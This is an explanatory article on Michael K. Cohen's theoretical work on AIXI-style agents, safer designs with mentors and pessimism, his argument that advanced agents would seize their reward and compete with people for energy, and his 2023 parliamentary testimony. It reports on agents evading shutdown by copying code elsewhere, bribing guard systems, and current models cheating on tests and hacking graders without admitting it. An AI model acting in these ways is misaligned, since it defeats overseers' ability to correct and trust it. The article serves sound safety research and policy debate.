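# Michael K. Cohen's path from AIXI theory to calls for regulating long-term planning agents

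## AIXI and Cohen's designs for safer agents

Michael K. Cohen is a computer scientist who studies how very capable artificial agents would behave and how people could keep control of them. In 2022 he argued that advanced agents would take control of their own reward, and in 2024 he and four co-authors proposed in the journal *Science* that governments ban the most capable agents that plan over long periods. He reached both positions through his work on the mathematics of idealised agents, and he was still publishing on that subject in 2026.

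His main collaborator in that subject has been Marcus Hutter, of Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, who co-wrote five of the seven papers on ML Anthology's *Cohen, Michael K* page. Cohen earned his doctorate at Oxford under Michael Osborne, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Our People* page lists him as a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley under Stuart Russell. LawZero, a Montréal organisation whose members include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also lists him on its team page, where his entry, *Michael Cohen*, gives Berkeley as his affiliation.

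### Reinforcement learning and AIXI

Reinforcement learning (RL) means training or programming an agent to choose actions that maximise a numerical reward over time. At each step the agent acts, then receives an observation and a reward, often on a scale from 0 to 1. A policy is a rule that picks the next action from the history so far. A world model is the agent's learned hypothesis about how its actions lead to observations and rewards. An agent may hold many world models at once and assign a probability to each.

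The horizon is how far into the future the agent counts the consequences of its actions. Designers commonly set it with a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that shrinks each later reward a little more. The first 44 steps carry 99% of the total weight when γ = 0.9, compared with the first 459 steps when γ = 0.99.

AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, combines these parts into an idealised agent. Slightly simplified, the rule as Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, state it has three lines:

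ξ = Σ w(ν) · ν, where w(ν) = 2^(−length of ν)

V(π, ν) = the expected value, under policy π in model ν, of (1 − γ) · (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

AIXI's policy = the π that maximises V(π, ξ)

The first line is a mixture ξ of every computable model ν of the environment. A model's starting weight halves with each extra bit needed to write it down. Bayes' rule then raises the weight of models that predicted the observations well and lowers the weight of the rest. The second line gives the value of a policy in one model, which is the expected sum of discounted rewards, rescaled to the same range as a single reward. In the third line, AIXI follows the policy with the highest value across the mixture.

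No computer can run this rule, because no program can work out the full mixture. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, defended using such agents anyway. They argued that "future AI" is an informal idea, and that until someone replaces it with a well-defined algorithm, "all design and analysis would be hand-waving". They cited chess and Go programs as a precedent, saying nobody could have conceived of AlphaZero before minimax, the impractical method of searching every line of play. Cohen gave a related reason in an interview on the Center for AI Policy's podcast, saying that nobody knows what code will run a future system, but its incentives follow from the criterion it uses to pick actions, and its beliefs should be roughly correct wherever it has evidence.

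*From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls the AIXI framework today's best understanding of machine intelligence in the limit, but notes that the theory has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI and that its more realistic versions remain impractical. AIXI is assumed to have unlimited computing time, and its mixture excludes other agents like itself because they are also uncomputable. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues try to close this gap in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). They also describe how much AIXI's behaviour depends on its starting weights. Under a "dogmatic" prior, AIXI assigns high probability to receiving zero reward forever if it departs from some fixed policy, so it may never depart from that policy, however poor it is.

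For Cohen's purposes, the largest gap between AIXI and real systems is that AIXI maximises expected reward by definition, whereas a neural network trained with rewards need not. Ebtekar and Cohen argue that AIXI is still a reasonable model of advanced agents because large networks, like AIXI, favour simple explanations. This supports a similarity in how the two predict, but leaves open whether they pursue reward in the same way.

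### Why learning everything is fatal

An agent that never tries anything new may miss the best course of action. Theorists have therefore looked for agents that are asymptotically optimal, meaning that in any computable environment, the value of their policy eventually approaches the best achievable from their situation at that time. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that such an agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

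For any course of action, such as jumping off a cliff, the proof uses an imaginary world identical to the real one except that trying the action one more time brings maximal reward for ever. The guarantee covers this world because a computer could simulate it, and nothing in the agent's history rules it out. An agent that stopped trying the action would do badly there and break its guarantee. It must therefore keep trying every computable course of action, for any number of steps, in every situation that keeps recurring. If opportunities for destruction also keep recurring, each with at least some fixed chance of success, one of them succeeds with probability 1. The agent can avoid this only if the opportunities stop recurring, which Cohen and colleagues count as incapacitation because any capable agent in the real world can normally find some way to destroy itself.

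The theorem needs one assumption about the real environment, called "No Heaven" in the paper, that no sequence of actions leads to near-maximal reward forever. Its conclusion holds for the known asymptotically optimal agents even without this assumption. Much of RL theory avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other, so that every mistake is reversible. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he could never safely find out.

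The theorem does not apply to AIXI, because AIXI lacks the guarantee and may stop exploring. In the paper's example, one action always gives a reward of 1/2. Another gives 0 before some unknown step and 1 from then on, or else always gives 0. If a simplified AIXI tries the second action at step 100 and gets 0, it assigns a probability of 102/103 to the action always giving 0. The expected value of trying it again is then less than the reward of 1/2 the agent would give up.

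An agent on its own cannot be both cautious and sure of learning the best policy everywhere. Cohen's solution was a mentor, a trusted human or policy that the agent lets choose its actions in some situations. The paper's agent, Mentee, defers to the mentor more often the more it stands to learn. Its performance comes to match or exceed the mentor's, and it need not try anything the mentor would never do.

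### The boxed agent

An agent's incentive to seize power over its own reward depends on its time horizon, because it gains from a takeover only if it counts the rewards that come afterwards. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter's 2019 paper, published at the AAAI conference in 2020, proposes a design called "Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence", in which the agent does not count those rewards.

1. A human operator sits with the computer in a sealed room. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types back text and a reward between 0 and 1.
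2. The agent works in episodes of fixed length. At the start of each, it takes its most probable world model and plans to maximise expected reward for that episode alone.
3. To leave, the operator presses a button. This ends the episode, with zero reward for any remaining steps, and only then does the door open.
4. Anything the operator does outside therefore comes too late to change the episode's rewards, and the agent gains nothing by influencing it.
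5. In some episodes a separate human mentor chooses the actions. The chance of this depends on how much the agent expects to learn, and it falls towards zero.

Cohen and colleagues proved that the agent eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor. They also found a gap in the fourth step. The agent has to learn what its reward is, and two models fit the evidence equally well as long as nobody has tampered with the computer. In one model the reward is the number the operator typed, and in the other it is whatever a certain memory cell holds. Under the memory-cell model, the agent could get more reward by tricking the operator into starting some process outside that later alters the cell.

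They fixed this by penalising each model for the memory it uses during an episode. A model in which outside events affect the current reward has to track those events while the episode runs, which should take extra memory. A model in which only the room affects the reward doesn't have to simulate the outside world until the door opens. A severe enough penalty brings the probability that the agent eventually uses only harmless models arbitrarily close to 1.

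The claim that modeling the outside world should take extra memory is an assumption, and the evidence for it is slight. Cohen and his coauthors looked at agents that scored above the median on a public leaderboard of reinforcement learning tasks and found that memory use rose with the size of the environment. They offered this as a proof of concept. The guarantee also holds only in the limit. For the period before that, they argued informally that the agent will learn that an open door means no more reward well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

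Even a harmless boxed agent is rewarded for convincing the operator, whether or not it is right. It is also of little use to a company that wants an agent to trade, negotiate or run a supply chain, because its advice leaves the room only when a person does. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that such an agent "couldn't really interface in a high frequency way with the economy".

### Pessimism

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) kept the long horizon but changed how the agent judges its options. The agent takes its world models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, say 95%. It evaluates each policy by its lowest expected reward across those models, instead of averaging over all models as AIXI does, and follows the policy with the highest such value.

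Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it too has a mentor. At each step it randomly draws one world model and one guess at the mentor's policy from its current beliefs. The mentor acts if the guessed policy would earn more in that model than the agent's own worst-case value plus a random margin, or if the worst-case value is zero. Over time the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the chance that it defers falls to zero.

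The safety result is that, for any event E that has never happened before and falls within a chosen class of computational difficulty, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to cause it first. The proof reverses the argument from the exploration paper. It considers a model that matches the real world except that reward drops to zero forever once E occurs. Until then, no evidence can distinguish this model from the true one, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed. The true model's weight is unlikely ever to drop far below its starting value, so if β is high enough, the alternative model very probably stays among those the agent considers plausible. While it does, the worst-case value of causing E is zero, and the agent picks another action or defers. Designers don't have to specify E, which matters because they cannot list every catastrophe in advance.

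The probability of success is at least 1 − (1 − β)/(c · w), where w is the starting weight of the true world model and c is the twin's weight relative to it. If c · w is one in a million, which is generous for a model of the whole world, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a long time first, so that the true model gains weight before the agent takes over. They call the general agent intractable and leave practical approximations to others.

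A pessimistic agent can do better than its mentor, not just copy it. If the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, and the reward is 1 for heads and 1/2 for tails, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time at any level of pessimism. Cohen and Hutter expected larger gains over human mentors in complex settings, but they had only informal arguments for this.

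*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024; appeared at a 2025 conference) moved this caution into a separate filter. The filter rejects an action if the probability of harm is too high under a cautious but still plausible theory. In a simulated gambling task, the filter's most cautious settings kept deaths low by rejecting almost every action.

### Golden Handcuffs

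In April 2026 Aram Ebtekar and Cohen published a simpler successor to the pessimistic agent. Like AIXI, it takes an ordinary average over models, but the scale of rewards makes it cautious. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's models allow for rewards as low as −L, where the designers choose a large L. Once the agent has long experience of good rewards, it expects that a novel scheme could raise its rewards only slightly but could lower them greatly.

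For example, suppose L = 99 and the agent already has a secure reward of 0.9 per step. A novel scheme would bring at most 1 per step but, with probability p, would yield −99 on every step from then on. Its value per step is at most (1 − p) − 99p, or 1 − 100p, so the agent refuses the scheme if p exceeds 0.1%. If the worst conceivable reward were 0 instead, the agent could accept a risk of up to 10%.

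Besides refusing a scheme, the agent has another safeguard. It lets a mentor choose the next action whenever the value of its best available plan falls to −1 or lower. In the illustration, this happens if even the best plan carries a 2% chance of the permanent penalty. The agent also hands control to a randomly chosen mentor for stretches of exploration, which grow longer and rarer over time.

Ebtekar and Cohen proved a bound on regret, the agent's shortfall against its best mentor. Over T steps, the number of steps at which the agent's prospects are noticeably worse than the best mentor's grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε), for any small positive ε. For a million steps, T^(2/3) is ten thousand, or 1% of the steps, ignoring constant factors. The 2020 agent had a guarantee only in the limit, with no rate, and it could learn from only one mentor.

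In their safety theorem, a moment is novel if a short program, reading the history as it unfolds, would halt at exactly that moment. The first occurrence of any simple event qualifies. AIXI's mixture includes worlds that match all past experience and then give a reward of −L forever from that moment, and the shorter the program, the more weight those worlds have. So if L is at least 2^(K + C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event and C is a fixed constant, the agent's own planning never triggers the event before a mentor does.

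Each extra bit in the description of a catastrophe doubles the L that the theorem requires. The illustrative L of 99 would cover only events that a program of six bits or fewer could recognise, even if C were negligible, and a 100-bit description requires an L above 10^30. A large L weakens the performance results, because the bound on how often the agent defers for safety grows in proportion to L and parts of the regret bound grow with its square. Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments, but they say that only experiments can show whether some setting gives enough safety and enough performance for real tasks.

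They also list limits that no choice of L removes. The agent is uncomputable, though they hope that existing machine-learning methods could approximate it. It treats good and bad novelty alike, so it cannot perform a simply described feat that is beyond every mentor, which is a heavy restriction on a system whose appeal is to surpass people. The guarantee holds only if the mentors never cause the catastrophe, even when they take over partway through a situation they did not create. Finally, the agent might build a successor without the same constraints, and a mentor who then took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor.

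## The 2022 argument that advanced agents will take control of their reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that, under six assumptions, a sufficiently advanced RL agent should be expected to take control of the physical process that delivers its reward and to leave people without the energy they need to survive. Cohen designed his boxed and pessimistic agents to be exceptions to this pattern.

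### The box and the camera

The paper's main example gives the designers a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1, which no real project has. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent has to learn from experience how its actions affect the reward.

As with the boxed agent's memory cell, two world models fit everything the agent has seen. Reward equals the number on the display in the box model and the number the camera sees in the camera model. The two numbers have always matched, because nothing has yet come between the display and the camera.

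The agent could find out by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward would match the number on the paper, which would refute the box model. No test could show that the reward follows the box rather than the camera, because the agent learns about the box only through the camera. More generally, when people send a reward to show that something in the world pleased them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what pleased them, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

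The box is right by definition, so nobody in this example has chosen a bad goal. For this reason, Cohen dislikes the common term "specification gaming", as he explained in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a long interview about the paper on the podcast Hear This Idea. The term suggests that a more careful designer could avoid the problem, but he thinks the problem arises because every reward must reach the agent through some physical channel.

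One of the hosts proposed covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen answered that the camera model would need only a small amendment, under which reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the "doesn't count" button. He conceded that enough such complications might make the camera model too complex for the agent to give it much weight, and said he would like someone to study this.

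### The six assumptions

In the interview Cohen went through the assumptions in order.

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would. Otherwise it might never think of the camera model. Cohen's example is an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, 50 times each, and does well only if it quickly works out what each game rewards.
2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty, so it sees the value of information. This gives it a reason to test the two models. Cohen expects ordinary progress in RL to produce such planning, though he has himself designed an agent that violates this assumption.
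3. Its starting beliefs do not favour the intended goal so strongly that it dismisses the camera model. This assumption fails for a chess program, because "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than a story about a planet with a computer on it that scores the game. It is more likely to hold for an agent whose job already requires it to understand cameras and computers.
4. Experiments are cheap. If they cost too much, the agent stays uncertain and carries on with its work.
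5. The agent's actions are rich enough that some sequence of them would give it the power to protect its reward, and it can find that sequence.
6. The agent beats weaker opponents whenever winning is possible. People would try to stop it, and this assumption makes them lose.

The first four assumptions lead the agent to tamper with its reward, and the last two make the tampering a catastrophe.

The second and fourth assumptions depend on the horizon, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose honest work pays 0.6 per step, while tampering pays 1 per step if the camera model is true and 0 if it is false. A single reversible test, which takes one step, shows whether the camera model is true. Let p be the probability the agent assigns to the camera model and T the number of steps it cares about.

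Never testing: 0.6 · T

Testing first: p · T + (1 − p) · 0.6 · (T − 1)

The test pays if p > 0.6 / (0.4 · T + 0.6)

A failed test loses the agent 0.6 once, while a successful one gains it 0.4 on every remaining step. Over a single step, the agent therefore needs to be more than 60% confident in the camera model for the test to be worthwhile. It needs about 13% confidence over ten steps and only about 0.15% over 1,000.

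The result also depends heavily on the test being reversible. If there is a 10% chance that people notice the test and switch the agent off for good, the threshold over 1,000 steps rises from 0.15% to about 17%. Cohen answers that a brilliant agent can usually find an experiment that sacrifices little reward. That is plausible for an agent with many ways to act, but less so for one that people watch closely.

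### From the test to the fight over energy

Once the agent has settled on the camera model, it can secure a reward of 1 by fixing paper in front of the lens. After that, it can improve its prospects only by reducing the chance that anything ever disturbs this setup. In The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter listed asteroids, cosmic rays and "meddling humans" among the threats. The agent can always reduce these risks a little further by using more energy, some of which people need to grow food.

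One host objected that a clever agent would find it easier to hack its own memory than to take over the world. Cohen replied that it would need to do both, because people would notice a hacked agent and shut it down the next day. He also doubted that other AI systems could guard against such an agent. A more advanced agent could offer the guards maximal reward forever if they stayed out of the way, and they would have no reason to refuse. This argument depends on the guards also maximising reward over a long horizon, since a guard that cared only about the next hour would gain little from the offer.

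The claim that the agent would never stop adding defences depends on using energy not in itself reducing the agent's reward, and on distant rewards counting almost as much as near ones. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would have almost no reason to prepare for an asteroid a million steps away, but it would still have a reason to deal with people who might switch it off tomorrow.

Cohen does not expect weaker agents to make smaller versions of the same attempt. An agent that did something that looked bad but fell short of a takeover would be switched off, so tampering would be a poor way for it to earn long-term reward. If he is right, good behaviour from today's systems is little evidence that later ones will behave well, and the argument is hard to test before agents become dangerous.

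### Five ways out

Cohen and colleagues discuss five approaches that might avoid the problem, and Cohen explained his view of each in the interview.

Myopia means giving the agent a short horizon, so that experimenting sacrifices a larger share of the reward it cares about. Cohen finds it hard to imagine a takeover by an agent that counts only the next hour of reward. But he worries that the agent could break the clock within an hour and a half and stop the signal that ends the hour, which would make its effective horizon longer than its designers intended.

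Cohen prefers imitation learning. A very good imitator of humans should not take over the world, since no human has ever done so. He said that ideally everyone would stick to imitation and ignore his own designs, but developers want systems that surpass people.

The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization as a way to do better than imitation while staying close to human behaviour. The system imitates a person as they would act on, say, their best day in a hundred. This is safe if the imitation is exact. But a realistic imitator can't predict exactly what a person would do in a new situation, so it assigns a small probability to many things no person would do. A system that aims for the best outcome in a trillion can raise the probability of an action up to a trillion-fold, which is more than enough to make a disastrous plan nearly certain if the imitator gives it one chance in a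 million.

The pessimistic agent relies on risk aversion, and its designers have to decide how pessimistic to make it. Cohen praised RAMBO, a similar but practical algorithm by Marc Rigter, Bruno Lacerda and Nick Hawes. In RAMBO, one neural network picks actions to maximise reward while another searches for a model of the world that fits past data but predicts low reward. Cohen thought it plausible that a scaled-up version could be both safe and superhuman.

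In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent watches what people do, infers their goal and pursues it. Cohen sees the same ambiguity here. The people's goal may have been to bring about good results, or it may have been to have human-like actions recorded on the machine. An agent that adopted the second interpretation would take over the machine to keep recording such actions. Cohen thinks an agent might find this interpretation less natural than the camera model, which would make the approach somewhat safer.

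### Keeping an agent close to human behaviour

Language-model developers already use a method closely related to quantilization. They train a model to predict human text, then train it further with rewards while penalising it for moving too far from the original. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how easily the new model's choices can be told apart from the original's. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024 preprint, UAI conference 2025), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues asked whether this penalty restrains an advanced agent.

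Cohen and his coauthors proved that limiting an agent's divergence from its original model may not prevent reward seeking if that model is an ideal Bayesian imitator, one that mixes every computable hypothesis about how people act. As in the proof about pessimistic agents, each hypothesis has a twin that matches it until some unprecedented event E, then switches to near-optimal reward seeking. If the twin's program is Δ bits longer, the imitator gives it at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original hypothesis. An agent can therefore wait for E and then follow the twin's policy, adding at most Δ bits of divergence in total.

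Δ is small when the event and the reward function are both simple to describe. More data from human demonstrators barely helps. Some simple events occur in the added data, but the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

In the experiment, Mixtral, an openly available language model, played both a teacher and a student in conversation. RL training changed only the teacher. A second model scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as reward. For each conversation of 256 tokens (pieces of words), the teacher had a fixed KL divergence budget of either 10 or 20 nats, the unit of divergence when logarithms are natural.

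With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned 0.5. The teacher used most of its budget early on to switch to silence, and staying silent used little more. It also changed from double to single line spacing, which made room for more empty replies. With 10 nats, its behavior shifted in the same direction but less completely. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the original model to the 10-nat teacher in 85% of comparisons and to the 20-nat teacher in 89%.

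A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who kept answering a student's remarks with silence, so the trained teacher was probably further from human behaviour than from the model that imitates it. This supports the central step of the theory, that an agent can exploit what an imitator fails to rule out while staying close to the imitator. But the experiment was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which they discarded because the agent had not learned to earn enough reward. Silence also happened to score well with this judge of sentiment, so the experiment did not test whether reward-maximising plans are simple in general.

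Their remedy is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of its plausible hypotheses, and uses the leftover probability to ask a person for help. If the true account of human behaviour is among those hypotheses, an agent that stays close to this imitator stays at least as close to people. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

### Changing what the agent maximises

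The 2022 argument concerns agents that maximise the reward they receive. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues showed that some other objectives remove the incentive to tamper. Hutter also co-wrote the 2022 paper.

They start with tampering that rewrites the reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a reward. Their fix is for the agent to score imagined futures with its current function, so that it gains nothing by rewriting the function. In their test world, the agent should carry diamonds to a goal area, but its initial function mistakenly rewards rocks until the agent visits a user who corrects the function.

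- A standard RL agent changes its settings so that both rocks and diamonds pay, then collects both.
- An agent that uses its current function, but foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and collects rocks.
- An agent that uses its current function and plans as if that function would govern all its later actions has no reason to avoid the user or touch the settings. It accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

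This does not solve the camera problem, because a function that rewards a high number in the image will also reward a high number on a piece of paper, even if the agent never touches the function. Everitt and colleagues propose calculating reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead. An agent that covered its own camera would still believe that the box showed 0.4, so it would gain nothing. The method works only if the reward function reads the agent's beliefs correctly and if observations sometimes reveal whether the task is done. Designers also still have to write a good reward function.

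Cohen did not discuss this work in the interview, but a host asked him why designers couldn't simply tell the agent to make the world better. He knew of no convincing way to turn that sentence into a program that picks actions accordingly, though he did not call it impossible. If the agent has to learn the goal from people instead, designers must specify how people's behaviour relates to what they want. The usual assumption is that people act roughly rationally, but Everitt and colleagues concede that this does not cover data the agent has corrupted. In principle, then, an agent can plan far ahead without intervening in its reward, but the known ways to build one need a goal that someone can write down or a reliable way to learn one.

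### Do trained systems pursue reward at all?

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) disputes an earlier step in the argument. Turner argues that reward is a signal that changes a network during training, and that this process does not in itself make the network pursue the signal. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led the robot to do so, and those are mostly about rubbish. If the robot later learns what the button does, it can foresee that pressing it would train it to press buttons and neglect rubbish. That outcome is bad by the goals it already has, so it leaves the button alone.

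The fact that training selects for high reward does not show that an agent will aim at reward, because training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward, such as a clean floor. Evolution selected for the number of surviving descendants, yet most people do not make that their aim. Turner agrees that AIXI would seize its reward but considers this irrelevant, because he knows of no reason to think that real training approaches AIXI. In 2023 he added that the essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, which developers commonly use on language models. These methods adjust behaviour directly from rewards without planning through a learned world model.

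Cohen replied on the Hear This Idea podcast that an agent facing one new game after another must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing, and that it can interfere with that observation. He also asked, about an agent that earns far more reward than any person could, "is that really going to happen without trying?" He said that evolution is slow and works only through real lives, so it has not yet adapted human behaviour to sperm banks, whereas an RL system with a world model can simulate situations it has never met and correct its behaviour in advance.

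Cohen accepts that a system trained on a narrow task may just have the goal of winning at chess. In his terms, such a system is so strongly biased towards the intended goal that the third assumption fails. He and Turner disagree about how often training produces that bias. Turner expects it by default, while Cohen thinks it would be hard to maintain in an agent that has to work out new goals as it acts. Cohen's replies are stronger for agents that learn their goals from a score while they act than for an assistant that is given its task in a written request it already understands. But such an assistant has also learned about rewards and graders from text before its RL training begins, and Turner said he had not yet analysed this complication.

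### What current cheating can tell us

Language-model agents now cheat on tasks fairly often. The UK's AI Security Institute counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of a test or does something the rules explicitly forbid. In July 2026, every model it tested on cybersecurity tasks sometimes tried to cheat, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, without being prompted. The institute treats these rates as lower bounds because the automated monitor that reads each model's reasoning and actions may miss cases. When asked afterwards, models often failed to admit that they had tried to cheat.

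*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes agents that write expected answers into their code or hack the tests that check their work, and that reason explicitly about fooling the grader. This somewhat supports Cohen's first assumption, since these agents evidently form ideas about how people will score them.

It is much weaker evidence that they would seize a reward channel. Everitt and colleagues distinguish reward tampering, which interferes with the reward process, from gaming, which earns reward by an unintended route but leaves the process intact. A model that breaks the rules of a hacking exercise is still trying to reach the exercise's target. Even an agent that alters a test may want to pass it, please the user or finish the job, and each motive would produce the same behaviour. A more direct experiment, suggested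 by Turner's definition of a reward optimiser, would offer an agent either reward without a completed task or a completed task without reward, and see which it reliably chooses.

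## The first calls for regulation and the January 2023 Commons testimony

Cohen raised the idea of a legal remedy soon after the 2022 paper appeared. In *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the University of Oxford's account of the paper for general readers, he asked, "Could policymakers craft laws that ensure we never deploy such advanced RL agents?" He also asked whether researchers could design agents that avoid the paper's assumptions, and what oversight this would take. Oxford did not date the account but directed readers to the fall issue of *AI Magazine*, which published the paper in 2022, so he very probably asked these questions before he spoke to Parliament.

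Cohen's technical work raises the question of regulation because a safe design does not stop another developer from building an unsafe agent. His designs also all give up some performance, which gives developers a reason to avoid them.

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee launched an inquiry into AI governance in October 2022. Cohen and his supervisor, Michael Osborne, submitted written evidence and then appeared together at the first public session on 25 January 2023 (officially transcribed in the committee's *Oral evidence*, 2023). Osborne told the MPs that AI was still "very far from human-level intelligence". ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, could not work out how to join two pieces of paper with only a pair of scissors and a sticking plaster.

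### The dog, the cupboard and the bear

Cohen's answer to a question from Tracey Crouch made headlines. She asked what risks AI posed to the people who use or encounter it, and he said that superhuman AI carried a different class of risk, "which is that it could kill everyone". By superhuman he meant AI that could do almost any task better than people.

Cohen explained the risk by comparing AI to animals trained with treats. A dog learns to do whatever earns them, but if it finds the treat cupboard, it can feed itself and no longer has to obey its trainer. A bear in the woods would probably take the bag of treats by force. The training method is the same in each case, but it works only while the animal cannot get at the treats. Cohen said that an AI able to take over its feedback would likewise behave completely differently from one that could not. He then repeated the 2022 argument about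 the fight over energy, without listing its six assumptions for the MPs.

Osborne had already told the committee about another dog, which was given steak in Paris in 1908 for rescuing a child from the Seine and then began pushing children in so that it could rescue them. That dog exploited a badly chosen reward, and its owners could have stopped it by no longer rewarding rescues. Cohen's dog takes the treats directly, and a trainer can't prevent that by rewarding a different behavior, because the treats still have to be kept somewhere.

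However, the bear analogy makes the argument look stronger than it is. Bears want food before anyone trains them, but the analogy assumes that training a network with rewards makes it want reward, which Alex Turner disputes.

### Which algorithms to regulate

Crouch took Cohen to mean that nothing could prevent this outcome. Cohen said regulation could, if it ruled out certain algorithms. She then asked how anyone could regulate AI without an agreed definition of it. Cohen replied that "AI is the wrong concept", because the danger came only from a specific subclass of algorithms. He proposed rules for "long-term-planning artificial agents using a learned model of the world". He did not explain the phrase to the MPs, but his earlier work suggests why he included each part.

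- "Planning" leaves out systems that only predict, such as a model that forecasts the weather or continues a text.
- "Long-term" leaves out agents with a short horizon, such as Cohen's boxed agent.
- "A learned model of the world" leaves out programs that plan with rules their programmers wrote, such as a traditional chess program. Such a program never has to work out where its reward comes from.

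The exemption for prediction would cover AI that imitates people, which Cohen considered safe and valuable. (In the transcript he speaks of training "a human to imitate AI", but he evidently meant the reverse.) He told the MPs that really good imitations could do much of people's work far more cheaply, and that the economy might grow "unfathomably".

Cohen also wanted regulators to examine the design of the algorithm that produces a model, rather than the model itself. Many researchers expect the most capable models to be black boxes whose internal workings nobody can fully interpret, so he thought rules that required inspectors to interpret them were less likely to succeed. Developers write the training algorithm themselves, and a regulator with access to it could read it.

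This division is clear at the extremes but less so for the systems that companies now sell. Cohen would permit the first stage of a language model's training, which only teaches it to predict text. The later training with rewards usually has no separate planning step, so a regulator who read only the code could not tell whether the model had learned to plan ahead. Lawmakers could cover any training that rewards distant results, but that might restrict many harmless systems. Or they could examine what the trained model does, which would bring back the inspection that Cohen hoped to avoid. He did not discuss such mixed systems at the hearing.

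Osborne endorsed everything Cohen had said about black boxes, but he had advised the committee to govern AI one application at a time. That approach suits the harms Osborne described, such as bias in hiring or in police use of facial recognition, better than it suits Cohen's concern. A long-term planner could have the same reason to seize its reward whether it was trading shares or running a warehouse.

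### The MPs' objections

Stephen Metcalfe asked whether people could just pull the plug. Cohen agreed that they could with the AI of the day, and said they wouldn't even need to. But he said that something much smarter than people would presumably give no sign of trouble while they could still stop it. If he were in its position, he might first use the internet to copy his code to a machine that nobody knew about. This answer depends on his view that weaker agents will not make clumsy attempts of this kind first, since a failed attempt would warn people while they could still pull the plug.

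Metcalfe called the scenario unrealistic and asked instead about repeatability, meaning whether a system reliably produces the results its users want. Cohen thought this was worth checking in some settings but said tests would not help much in predicting a catastrophe. He developed this point in 2024.

Aaron Bell compared the danger to fears that the particle accelerator at CERN might accidentally end the universe. Cohen said that both worries could seem reasonable at first, but that academics had looked more closely at CERN and found no cause for concern, whereas a closer look at AI had confirmed the problem. He overstated the agreement among experts. Scientists who prepared a report for the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul still found no consensus on how likely a loss of control was, as the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee noted in *Governance of artificial intelligence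 (AI)* (2024).

Katherine Fletcher suggested that regulators could make an AI aware that it depends on people for its electricity and is "beholden to a higher master". Cohen said that a sufficiently advanced system would start to worry about power failures without such a rule, and he was less confident that anyone could write one. His 2022 argument implies that this worry would give the system a reason to take control of its power supply rather than obey people.

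### The button on Mars

Bell also doubted that regulation could work, because it would have to be global and nobody would be bound to follow it. Cohen asked the MPs to imagine a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that would actually kill everyone. If every country understood this, he said, there would be no space race to reach it.

The argument holds if every country is certain of the danger, but it weakens quickly with doubt. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a country values its own dominance at +1, a rival's dominance at −1 and human extinction at −10, and assigns probability q to the button killing everyone.

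If no rival is racing, pressing is worth (1 − q) − 10q = 1 − 11q, and staying at home is worth 0.

If a rival will press anyway, pressing first is worth 1 − 11q, and letting the rival press is worth −(1 − q) − 10q = −1 − 9q.

If the country has no rival, it holds back when it puts the risk above one in 11, or about 9%. If it expects a rival to press the button, it does better to press first unless it is certain the button is deadly, because a deadly button would kill it either way. Each country therefore needs good reason to believe that the others also see the danger and are holding back.

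In real life there is also no single button to avoid, because each more capable planning agent may bring profit or military advantage until one is capable enough to take over, and nobody knows where that point lies. Cohen said that safer algorithms would still offer "extraordinary economic value". Restraint would then mean giving up less profit, but a country might still want the more dangerous algorithms for an advantage over its rivals.

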